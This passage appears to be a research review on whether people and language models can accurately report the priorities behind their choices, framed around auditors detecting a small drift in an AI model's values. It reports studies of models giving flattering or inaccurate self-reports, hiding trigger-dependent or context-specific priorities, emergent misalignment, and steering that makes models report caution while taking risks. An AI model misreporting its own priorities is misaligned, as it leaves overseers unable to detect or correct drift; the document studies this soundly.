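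The correlation between stated percentages and revealed weights averaged 0.54 across the seven attributes, compared with 0.39 for the ratings from 1 to 9. Fourteen choices give only rough estimates of seven weights, so the researchers also simulated parents who followed their stated percentages exactly. These simulated parents averaged 0.77. The real parents therefore reported their weights more accurately than 0.54 suggests. They may have been more accurate still, because the simulated parents always picked the school with the highest score and real people are less consistent.

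Cash and Oppenheimer then worked out which school each parent would pick using the stated weights and which using the revealed weights. The two predictions differed in 464 of 2,828 choices, or 16%. In their other studies, which included people without children, the figure was between 18% and 21%.

In the business-plan example, the assistant's drift changed about 13% of decisions. Measured in decisions, the error in the parents' stated weights was 16%, slightly larger than the entire change an auditor would be looking for. The comparison is loose because the parents had three options and some of the 16% is error in the fitted weights.

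### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between 0.54 and the figures above 0.80 may arise because the studies used different statistics. Morris and colleagues compared different attributes within one person. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and asked whether the people who gave it more weight also reported doing so. Three made-up parents show how much the two measures can differ. The numbers are percentage weights for test results, graduation rate and commute, in that order.

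| Parent | Revealed weights | Stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 46, 34, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
| Tom | 50, 30, 20 | 47, 33, 20 |
| Ruth | 54, 26, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |

Within each parent, the correlation between revealed and stated weights is at least 0.97, but across the three parents, the correlation for test results is exactly zero. Ines and Ruth give the same answer even though their real weights on test results differ by eight points, the size of the assistant's drift.

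The correlation within each person can therefore be high even when people are completely insensitive to the kind of difference that matters here. Morris and colleagues' participants probably weren't as insensitive as these parents. If the participants had only been repeating what most people care about, the observers could have done the same and scored just as well.

The two studies also fitted people's choices differently. Morris and colleagues had 100 choices from each person and allowed for shortcuts. Cash and Oppenheimer had 14 from each person and used a method that fills gaps in one person's data with information from everyone else. This method is sensible for a short survey, but it tends to make people look more alike, which could hide real differences that the parents had reported correctly.

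Excluding people who had relied on a single attribute lowered the averages only slightly, so the number of attributes people used explains less than one might expect.

The subject of the choice seems to matter more. With nearly the same method, Morris and colleagues got correlations of 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. Good dialogue and a good plot often go together in real films, which may make it harder to estimate their separate weights and harder for people to notice them. With schools, parents may not want to admit how much racial mix matters to them, but this can't fully explain the result, because Cash and Oppenheimer dropped that attribute in another study and the average correlation was only 0.48.

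People seem to know a fair amount about their weights when they have just made many choices between clearly described options. Their reports may not be precise enough, though, to distinguish a weight of 60 from one of 52.

### Would people notice a change?

The studies by Morris and colleagues and by Cash and Oppenheimer measure how accurately people report their weights at one time, not whether those reports track changes. In their models, Morris and colleagues assume that each person's weights stayed the same throughout. As a future test of introspection, they suggest altering how people choose in a hard-to-predict way, then asking them how their process changed. Researchers could also follow gradual changes with the "rolling regression" used in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), which re-estimates weights over a moving window of judgements, and compare the results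 with repeated self-reports.

How accurately people report a weight at one time doesn't determine how well their reports track changes in it. Someone who always overstates the weight of honesty by 12 points would still report an eight-point fall in full. But if the errors had that average size and were independent each time, two reports from a person who hadn't changed would typically differ by about 17 points (12 × √2), so an eight-point fall would be hard to detect. Researchers can't tell from a single round of reports which kind of error people make.

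Some of the older experiments come closer to testing sensitivity. Nisbett and Wilson describe an unpublished study in which 60 students estimated how people had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some of the students first learned how one participant had behaved. This information strongly influenced the estimates in some cases and had no effect in others, but these students reported relying on it moderately every time.

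Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman on opinions about busing children to integrate schools. High-school students gave their opinions and, a week or two later, discussed the subject with a student whom the researchers had given arguments for the other side. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. When the researchers asked them to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check, these students on average remembered having opposed busing all along. None said the discussion had changed their position.

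Changing sides on busing is a much bigger shift than a drift from 60 to 52, and the students were reporting opinions rather than weights. But they reported their new opinions without difficulty, and the researchers could see the change because they had kept the original answers. An auditor who asked only "Have your priorities changed?" would have missed it.

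## Can a language model state the weights that drive its choices?

Researchers can set a language model's weights in advance, which nobody can do with a person. They fine-tune the model on choices that follow weights they have picked, then ask it what its weights are. If they pick weights that common sense wouldn't suggest, the model can't do well by guessing.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, could state the weights that drive their choices. Earlier experiments had shown that a model fine-tuned to take risks could describe itself as risk-seeking. The new test required much more detail, with five numbers for each of 100 kinds of decision.

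### Random weights for invented characters

The team invented 100 characters, most with familiar names, and gave each one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The team drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, separately for each character. A negative weight meant the character wanted less of that attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

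Each character chose the option with the higher weighted total, with every attribute measured as a fraction of its range. Suppose Macbeth's weights were 80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height. If one condo exceeded another by half the range in floor area and a quarter of the range in ceiling height, it would gain 40 points for area (80 × 0.5) and lose 10 for height (40 × 0.25). Macbeth would choose it if the two condos were otherwise equal.

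The team fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The examples contained the options and the choices but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, every one in a separate conversation. From these choices, the team estimated the revealed weights with logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict a series of either-or choices. The revealed weights correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the models had learned the characters' tastes well but not perfectly, the team compared each model's reports with its revealed weights rather than the assigned ones.

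The team showed each model two options as before, but told it to answer only with the weight it had given each attribute, from −100 to 100. The team asked ten times for each character, each time in a new conversation, and averaged the answers. Unlike the observers in the study of homes and films, the models therefore couldn't work out the weights by looking back at the choices.

Across the 500 weights, the correlation between reported and revealed weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The team also asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the same questions. Their reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' revealed weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models were doing more than guessing what most people want in a condo.

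The models may have had more self-knowledge than their answers showed. The question didn't define negative numbers, so a model that strongly preferred quiet condos could reasonably answer 80 for noise, because noise mattered a lot, or −80, because it preferred less of it. The question also didn't give the range of each attribute, and an attribute's importance has no definite size without one. The models could only have inferred the ranges from the examples.

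### Practice at reporting

In a second round of fine-tuning, the team trained the models on reports of the assigned weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. If the training reports had contained the revealed weights instead, the models might have improved just by learning how their choices tended to deviate from the assigned weights, for example towards common sense.

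Training on accurate reports also helped the models report weights that nobody had trained into them. The team added 100 more characters and had the models make 100 choices for each, relying on their own ideas of what the character would prefer, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. After the training, the correlation between reported and revealed weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

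This transfer is the most promising result for auditors, who mostly want to know about weights nobody intended. But it's unclear how much of the gain came from better self-knowledge, because the practice examples also showed the models how to use the scale, including the negative half. A model that had been answering 80 for noise and learned to answer −80 would score much better without any gain in self-knowledge. Common sense probably contributed too, since a model that predicts people will like cheap cereal will both choose it for Jean Valjean and report a preference for low prices.

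Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models came close to the best human result, a correlation of about 0.80, though the human figure is an average of correlations calculated separately for each person.

### Choices that change before the reports do

A single test after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the reports changed along with the choices during training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family and tested them at intervals during training. They never trained the models to report their weights. For each character, they calculated the correlation between the five reported weights and the five revealed ones, then averaged the correlations across characters.

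Before any training, every model except the smallest gave reports that matched its choices better than chance, probably because common sense guided both. Training then replaced these ordinary preferences with random ones. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the correlation between choices and the new weights soon reached 0.82, but the correlation between reports and choices was only 0.25. After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no practice at reporting.

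A model's behaviour can therefore change well before its self-report does. An auditor who questioned the model between the two changes would have learned little about how it was choosing. A business could easily end up with a model in this state, because it has no obvious reason to keep fine-tuning once the model makes the choices the business wants.

The delay doesn't always occur. When Atkinson and colleagues let the same model reason in writing before it answered, agreement stayed fairly high throughout training. The model may have worked out its weights by imagining a few choices. Reasoning may also have moved its early choices closer to common sense, which would raise agreement without any self-knowledge. The test covered a single training run, but it gives auditors a good reason to let a model think before it describes itself.

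Google's Gemma-4 models didn't show the delay either. In some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version, choices and reports improved together. In all the other runs where the choices followed the new weights closely, the correlation between reports and choices ended at 0.3 or lower. This low correlation is worse for an auditor than a delay, because waiting wouldn't have helped.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, with correlations of around 0.9, but only the largest showed signs of recovering its ability to report. The figure of 0.83 came from a further run of that model. The researchers had selected the training settings for that run from 15 combinations, partly for accurate reports, so the figure is closer to a best case than a typical one.

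The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did worse than chance. Their reports correlated negatively with their choices, so they tended to report high weights for things that counted for little, or even against an option, when they chose. Atkinson and colleagues have only a tentative explanation, involving where in the model the new preferences end up.

### Why early layers matter

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers. The researchers trained a small set of added parameters in every layer and left the original ones unchanged, so they could switch off the additions layer by layer and see at which layers the choices and reports changed. The changes came five or six layers earlier in the later version, whose reports were accurate, than in the version whose reports were poor.

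One possible reason is that the parts of a model that put its preferences into words operate in certain layers. Preferences stored in later layers could still affect a choice but would come too late to affect how the model describes its preferences.

The researchers tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and had failed to report accurately after ordinary training. When they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still learned to choose well and its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between reports and choices was about zero or negative. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models may have stored their preferences only in the later layers, which would fit their negative scores, but this is speculative.

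Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a different task and found a similar gap between the information in a model's internal activity and the model's answers. They altered this activity while the model read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence it was. Early in the model's original training, a simple classifier that read the internal activity was right 98% of the time, while the model itself answered at chance, 11%. In the finished model, the figures were 99% and 90%, but the model's accuracy was only 38% when the researchers altered layer 6 instead of layer 0.

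If location matters this much, two models could make the same choices but give very different reports, so Atkinson and colleagues looked for internal differences that would tell such models apart. They further trained both the earlier and later versions of the 32-billion-parameter model on one new character at a time, which produced 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned from the same data and chose well, but only one reported accurately.

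For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly added parameters contributed to its choices and, separately, to its reports. They then measured the similarity of the two patterns, where 1 means they match and 0 means they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the models with inaccurate ones.

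The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their behaviour, which is good evidence that their choices and reports use some of the same parts.

This test could help an auditor with access to a model's parameters decide whether the model's reports deserve attention, without judging their content. So far it works only for groups of models, because the scores of models that report accurately overlap with the scores of those that don't. It also does not measure how far any weight has moved.

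### From correlations to points

To convert a correlation of 0.54 or 0.83 into a typical error in points, an auditor also needs to know how spread out the weights are. Weights spread evenly from −100 to 100 have a standard deviation of 200 / √12, or 57.7. An auditor who ignored the reports and guessed zero every time would have a typical error of about 58 points (measured as the root mean square, which counts large errors more heavily than a plain average does). If the auditor instead estimates the weights from the reports with the best-fitting straight line, the typical error falls to 57.7 × √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation.

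| Source of the estimate | Correlation | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing zero every time | 0 | 58 |
| Qwen3 32B, earlier in training | 0.25 | 56 |
| GPT-4o, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 49 |
| GPT-4o, after practice | 0.74 | 39 |
| Qwen3 32B, later in training | 0.83 | 32 |

GPT-4o's reports before practice reduce the error by only about a sixth, and even the best reports in the table reduce it by less than half.

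We can put the assistant that weighs honesty against comfort on the same scale by fixing honesty's weight at 100. Comfort's weight then rises from 100 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 67 before the drift to 100 × 0.48 / 0.52 = 92 after it. This increase of about 26 points is smaller than the typical error in every row. Reducing the error to half the size of the drift would take a correlation of about 0.97.

These errors are approximate, especially for Qwen3, because Atkinson and colleagues averaged correlations across characters and rescaled each character's weights so that the largest was 100. The revealed weights are also estimates, based on 50 choices per character in one study and 16 in the other, and errors in these estimates make the reports look less accurate than they are. This effect may be small, though. If the true correlation for GPT-4o were 0.65 instead of 0.54, the typical error would still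 be 44 points.

More seriously, a model can get a high correlation even if its reports contain no information about the size of any weight. Suppose it answered 50 for everything a character wanted more of and −50 for everything the character wanted less of. If it always got the direction right, its reports would have a correlation of 0.87 with evenly spread weights, higher than any figure in the table. The correlation would fall to 0.54 if it got the direction right only 81% of the time.

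The models' reports in these studies probably reflected the sizes of the weights to some extent, but the correlations don't show how much. The honest assistant's weights on honesty and comfort are both positive before and after the drift. Only their sizes change, so a report that conveyed only directions would stay the same. Researchers could fairly easily check how well reports track size by comparing the absolute values of the reported and revealed weights.

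### When errors cancel

As with people, an error that a model repeats in both reports cancels out when an auditor compares them, so the chance of detecting a drift depends on how much of the error stays the same. GPT-4o's typical error is 49 points. Suppose 48 points of it are constant and 10 vary from one report to the next. (The parts combine as squares, and 48² + 10² is about 49².) Two reports from an unchanged model would then typically differ by 10 × √2, or 14 points, and a 26-point drift would be reasonably easy to detect. If the constant and varying parts were instead about 35 points each, two reports would typically differ by about 49 points, and the auditor could not distinguish the drift from this ordinary variation. The correlation would be 0.54 in both cases.

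Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports for each character, and Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24, which should have removed much of the variation between answers. Most of the remaining error is therefore probably constant, meaning that the model would repeat it if asked again.

But as a model drifts, the errors in its reports may change too, as they did in the 32-billion-parameter model. Between the two points in its training, its choices moved only somewhat closer to the assigned weights, while the correlation between its reports and choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83. Its reports must have changed a great deal even though its choices had largely settled. An auditor who saw only the reports might have concluded that the model's values were shifting rapidly.

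Medical researchers have a related debate about questionnaires. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* distinguishes the validity of a single score from the validity of a change in score, which it calls responsiveness. A questionnaire could in principle have only one of these. Lindeboom, Sprangers and Zwinderman (2005), in *Responsiveness*, discuss a hypothetical example by Guyatt and colleagues in which four patients with lung disease score 5, 9, 13 and 17. An exercise test shows that all four improve greatly after treatment, but their questionnaire scores don't change. On a second questionnaire, the same patients start at 8 or 9 and rise to 15.

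Lindeboom and colleagues consider this example very unlikely in practice. They took three real questionnaires and removed questions one or two at a time, beginning with those that contributed most to reliability. As the questionnaires became less reliable, they also became less sensitive to changes in patients' health, and the rank correlations between reliability and sensitivity were between 0.90 and 1.00. This suggests that ways of asking which distinguish well between systems will usually detect change well too. However, a stroke or an operation usually changes how a patient interprets the questions less than fine-tuning might change how a model reports.

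Small drifts also pose a statistical problem. Suppose an auditor collects 200 reported weights before and after an update and wants to know which ones moved. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives a formula for the reliability of the differences, meaning roughly the share of their variation that isn't measurement noise:

(R₁ + R₂ − 2C) / (2 − 2C),

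where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of reports and C is the correlation between the sets. If both reliabilities are 0.90 and the correlation is 0.60, the differences have a reliability of 0.75. If the correlation is 0.88, their reliability is only 0.17. A small drift leaves the two sets of weights almost identical, so the correlation between them will be high, and most of the apparent changes will be noise even though each set is reliable on its own.

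### Where an accurate report comes from

Whether a report stays accurate after future changes depends partly on how the model produces it. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might change how a model chooses condos and also store a separate fact, such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings". A report based on that fact would be accurate without depending on the process behind the choices. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes this as a general problem for experiments on introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical of several other claims about introspection in language models. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing but agree that the models may have been reporting stored facts.

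A stored fact is useful to an auditor while it is true, but it can go out of date. Morris and Plunkett point out that training can't store a fact about every situation, so reports based on stored facts may fail in unfamiliar ones. If the assistant began to put comfort first, but only with bereaved users, it might keep repeating a stored fact about its usual priorities. The similarity test suggests that accurate reporters don't rely entirely on separately stored facts, since their choices and reports partly depend on the same parameters.

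Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested whether a model's accurate reports about its internal activity stay accurate when that activity is changed. They trained a small Llama model to report how active one of its artificial neurons was while it read a text. Its reports were accurate on new texts. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's activity with a different value, and for many neurons the reports barely reflected the new value. The model had apparently learned to predict the activity from other information that usually accompanied it.

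When the researchers included overwritten activity values in the training, the reports reflected those changes much better and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. A neuron's activity is much simpler than a priority between two values, but the result suggests that models could be better trained to report their weights by repeatedly changing the weights and rewarding reports that change with them.

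### Invented tastes and a model's own priorities

The weights in the main experiments belonged to fictional characters choosing goods, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. These may be easier for models to report than their own values, because developers haven't trained them to give an approved answer about condos. Plunkett and colleagues also told the models which five attributes to consider, but an auditor asking about honesty often wouldn't know which other considerations to list.

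In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) studied models' existing priorities rather than training in new ones for the experiment. They had models from four families, including GPT-5-mini, choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy. The models also said which attribute had mattered most to each choice. The researchers fitted weights to the choices in 400 problems and tested the weights on another 100.

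The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices. In 61.0% of cases, the attribute a model named was the one that should have contributed most according to the fitted weights. The models weren't picking attributes at random. When the researchers replaced one of the drug attributes with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named the irrelevant attribute.

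Errors in the fitted weights could explain some of the mismatch, but probably not most of it. In 314 cases where the fitted weights pointed to a different attribute from the one the model had named, the researchers removed the information about one attribute and asked again. The model's choice changed 59% of the time when they removed the attribute indicated by the fitted weights, compared with 36% when they removed the one the model had named.

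The models' answers were least reliable in close cases. When one attribute contributed much more to a choice than the rest, the named attribute differed from the fitted one 11% of the time. When the two largest contributions were nearly equal, the named and fitted attributes differed 42% of the time. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since neither attribute clearly mattered most. But a small drift changes which attribute matters most only when the top two are close, and in those cases the models' answers are a poor guide.

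## Do a model's self-descriptions move when its priorities move?

If an assistant is only repeating a stored fact when it says that honesty matters more to it than comfort, it may keep saying so even after its weights drift. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls a description "grounded" if it would have changed had the model's internal state been different.

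Lindsey tested for grounding by inserting patterns of activity that represented concepts, such as text in capital letters, into Claude models and asking whether they noticed an unexpected thought. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time under favourable settings. Grounded reports are therefore possible but unreliable, at least for single concepts in two older models. Researchers have also changed models' preferences and behaviour, sometimes reversing them completely.

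### Models trained to take risks

In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Tell me about yourself*, which later experiments on this question build on. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the models were trained on choices between a risky and a safe option in various invented situations. The correct choice was always the same kind of option, but the options weren't labeled as risky or safe. Models that learned to pick the risky option then described themselves as risk-seeking.

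Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained it, for example, to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. They then asked it for one-word answers to questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. They classified 100% of its responses as self-aware, even when they trained only a minimal set of added parameters in a single layer.

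A perfect score on a large change is only weak evidence that a model can report a small one. A model that slightly prefers risk and a model that always takes it should both answer "risk". Bozoukov and colleagues also asked for a rating from 0 to 100, but they reported only the share of responses that counted as self-aware, so this doesn't show whether a bolder model gives a higher number. The training examples were also as one-sided as possible. In the honesty example, this would be like training an assistant to put comfort first every time, rather than moving its weights from 60 and 40 to 52 and 48.

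Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of how training a model on choices can change its self-description. They found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B worked mostly by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in one direction. When the model had learned to play safe, the words most closely associated with this direction included "cautious" and several foreign words for reducing or lowering. A steering vector trained directly on the choices also changed the self-description. The researchers suggest that the model already had an internal representation of caution, which it used for many purposes, and that training made it more active.

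They had less success with a priority that depended on context. They trained the model to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. It learned this almost perfectly but couldn't report that its behaviour depended on a trigger. The models in *Tell me about yourself* had done better on this test, so the failure isn't universal. Still, it suggests that an assistant that is less frank with bereaved users might not mention this to an auditor.

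### Models that became harmful and then recovered

Narrow training can make a model broadly harmful, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect, partly reversed it, and checked whether the models' self-descriptions changed too. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code.

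To measure behaviour, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. They collected ten responses to each prompt and kept only the most harmful. For the self-assessments, the models placed themselves between six pairs of opposites, such as good and evil or honest and dishonest, in several question formats. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst. Each table cell gives the scores for the original, misaligned and realigned models, in that order.

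| Model and training data | Harmfulness of responses | Self-assessed misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, trivia | 0.07, 0.80, 0.18 | 0.01, 0.69, 0.06 |
| Mini, trivia | 0.08, 0.60, 0.52 | 0.02, 0.67, 0.26 |
| Nano, trivia | 0.07, 0.73, 0.60 | 0.09, 0.65, 0.14 |
| Full size, code | 0.07, 0.41, 0.17 | 0.01, 0.51, 0.14 |
| Mini, code | 0.08, 0.56, 0.32 | 0.02, 0.28, 0.29 |
| Nano, code | 0.07, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.09, 0.35, 0.23 |

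The harmfulness scores varied a lot from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.18 for the original models and 0.27 to 0.41 for the fine-tuned ones. Each fine-tuned model's self-assessments varied less across the six pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.13.

Every model described itself as worse after the harmful training, and five of the six described themselves as better after the corrective training. Across the 15 versions, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-reports can be a useful but not sufficient warning sign, which seems right for changes this large.

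Smaller changes in harmfulness and self-assessment match less well. In the nano model trained on trivia, the corrective training undid about 20% of the rise in harmfulness but 91% of the rise in self-assessed misalignment. An auditor who relied on the self-assessment would have thought the problem was nearly fixed. In the mini model trained on code, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.32, but the self-assessment didn't improve.

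Part of this mismatch may come from keeping only the worst of ten responses. A model that gives a harmful response 30% of the time has a 97% chance of giving at least one in ten tries. If the rate falls to 10%, that chance falls only to 65%. The nano model's typical behaviour may therefore have improved more than its score suggests, and its self-assessment may have been more accurate than it looks.

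The trivia results could also arise without any self-knowledge. A model that has learned to give wrong answers may also give a wrong answer to "Are you good or evil?" Training on correct answers would then restore the old self-description whether or not the behaviour recovered, which is roughly what happened in the nano model. This explanation doesn't work for the models trained on code, whose self-assessments moved less on average. But these models often produced random or irrelevant text, and the researchers scored ambiguous answers to some questions as 0.5, which alone would raise a score that started near zero.

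Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and authority. They scored answers from −0.5 (the side the original model favoured) to 0.5 (the opposite side). The models trained on trivia went from −0.17 to 0.09 and then, after the corrective training, to −0.30, with standard deviations of about 0.2. The models trained on insecure code went from −0.17 to −0.29, further towards the original model's side, even though they now described themselves as more harmful. Some of the questionnaire's items are ambiguous, which may explain the contradiction. But if two forms of self-report can indicate opposite directions for a large change, neither is likely to be reliable for a small one.

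### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

Misaligned models differ from ordinary assistants in ways that are easy to put into words. Without such a contrast, a model's self-description may contain very little that is specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. They used 12 models from six developers, counting versions with and without written reasoning separately.

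Each evaluation measured a model's behaviour under a range of conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the conditions were academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The model then predicted its rate for each subject. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates would mean that the model could predict in which subjects it was more likely to give in. The table gives the averages over all models and evaluations.

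| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's self-report, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its self-report, given its own results under other conditions | 0.19 |
| Its self-report, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' self-reports, given the same questions | 0.35 |
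| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. This comparison is slightly unfair, because averaging cancels some of the errors in the individual predictions. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also compared each model's answers with the behaviour of one model at a time. The answers correlated only slightly better with the model's own behaviour (0.27) than with another model's (0.25).

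This isn't just because all models behave alike. On tests of knowledge, where models tend to find the same subjects difficult, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. On tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policies, the share was as high as 97%, and the models still predicted their own behaviour poorly. But the agent tests were also harder to predict because the models saw only the start of each task and had to imagine the rest.

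The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's pushback on any subject. A constant bias would cancel out when an auditor compared two reports, but an answer already at zero can't fall if behaviour improves, and it may stay at zero if behaviour gets slightly worse. The assistant in the honesty example might say both before and after its drift that it "almost never" withholds the truth, although it does so in 33% of cases before and 46% after.

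Blandfort and Pawar measured differences between situations at one time, not changes in a model. Their correlations also ignore the average level of the predictions, so they would not show whether a model's reports rose and fell with its overall sycophancy. After they accounted for how other models behaved, self-reports based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, and 0.21 for sycophancy. This is a hint of more specific self-knowledge, but they warn that it could instead reflect skill at reading the questions.

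Researchers tried to teach four models about themselves by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of predictions they had practised, but the fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so their self-descriptions were partly out of date. An auditor who trains a model to report its priorities would have to measure its choices again afterwards.

### Steering choices and descriptions separately

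Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of choices and self-reports, in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They added steering vectors to the internal activity of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, instead of training them. This let them apply the same change while a model made choices and while it described itself.

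The models took two standard tests of risk-taking. In the Columbia Card Task, a player decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that most earn points but a few carry a large penalty. In the other test, a player decides how many times to pump up a balloon that earns money with each pump but can burst. The models also described themselves by answering a general personality questionnaire and another about how likely they would be to do 30 risky things, such as gambling.

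The researchers built steering vectors from several sources. For vectors based on a model's own choices, they showed the model different versions of the card task and sorted these by how many cards it was inclined to turn over. They then subtracted its average internal activity on the cautious half from its average on the bold half. For vectors based on descriptions, they did the same with texts about people who seek thrills and people who avoid them. Other vectors came from broad personality descriptions that never mentioned risk and from instructions such as "Take maximum risks".

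Any push to a model's internal activity can disturb its answers a little, so the researchers also steered each model in eight random directions at the same strength. They measured every effect in standard deviations of the random-steering effects, and counted it only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction. The table gives the median effects at the standard strength.

| Source of the steering vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
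|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 for personality, 33.4 for risky activities |

Steering vectors built from a model's own choices changed its choices but hardly affected how it described itself. Vectors built from descriptions did the reverse. Task instructions affected both, but much of their effect on choices came from superficial cues, such as wording about large quantities. Removing these cues left 32% of the instructions' effect on choices, compared with 74% for the vectors built from choices.

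An effect of 42 is smaller than it sounds, because the unit is based on random steering, which does very little. One of the vectors built from choices in the card task changed the log-odds of turning over more than half the cards by 0.85 between its cautious and bold settings, enough to raise a 40% chance to 61%. The assistant's drift in the honesty example lowers its rate of telling the truth from 67% to 54%, so the two changes are at least of a similar order.

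Kocielnik and colleagues then varied the steering strength from half to eight times the standard level. The average effect on choices of the vectors built from choices peaked at 108, at three times the standard strength. At the highest strength, half of the choices were close to the limits of the tasks. Their average effect on self-report stayed between 1.8 and 3.4 at all strengths, within the range expected from random steering. Vectors built from descriptions had average effects on choices of no more than 1.3 at any strength.

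The researchers could also push a model's choices and self-descriptions in opposite directions by combining two vectors and reversing one of them. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. Some steered models therefore reported more caution while taking more risks.

The models may still have described themselves accurately in this experiment. The vectors built from choices on one task kept only about 7% of their effect on the other. A model that turns over more cards but pumps the balloon no more than before hasn't become a risk-taker in general, so it would be right not to change its answers about gambling. The steering produced something closer to a context-specific priority, which the general questionnaires didn't detect.

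Descriptions may also have failed to affect choices because the steering was too weak. Even at the highest strength, steering towards thrill-seeking changed self-report only about a fifth as much as the same text did as an ordinary prompt. However, increasing the strength sixteenfold produced no sign of an effect on choices.

### Values that tilt an answer

A model can also be wrong about whether its values affected a particular answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate, as accurately as they could, quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned that, because of a bet with a friend, they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a cut-off and to a bad cause if it didn't. In other conversations, the causes were swapped. The cut-off was the median of the model's estimates without the bet, so if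 the model ignored the bet, its estimates should have favoured the good cause half the time.

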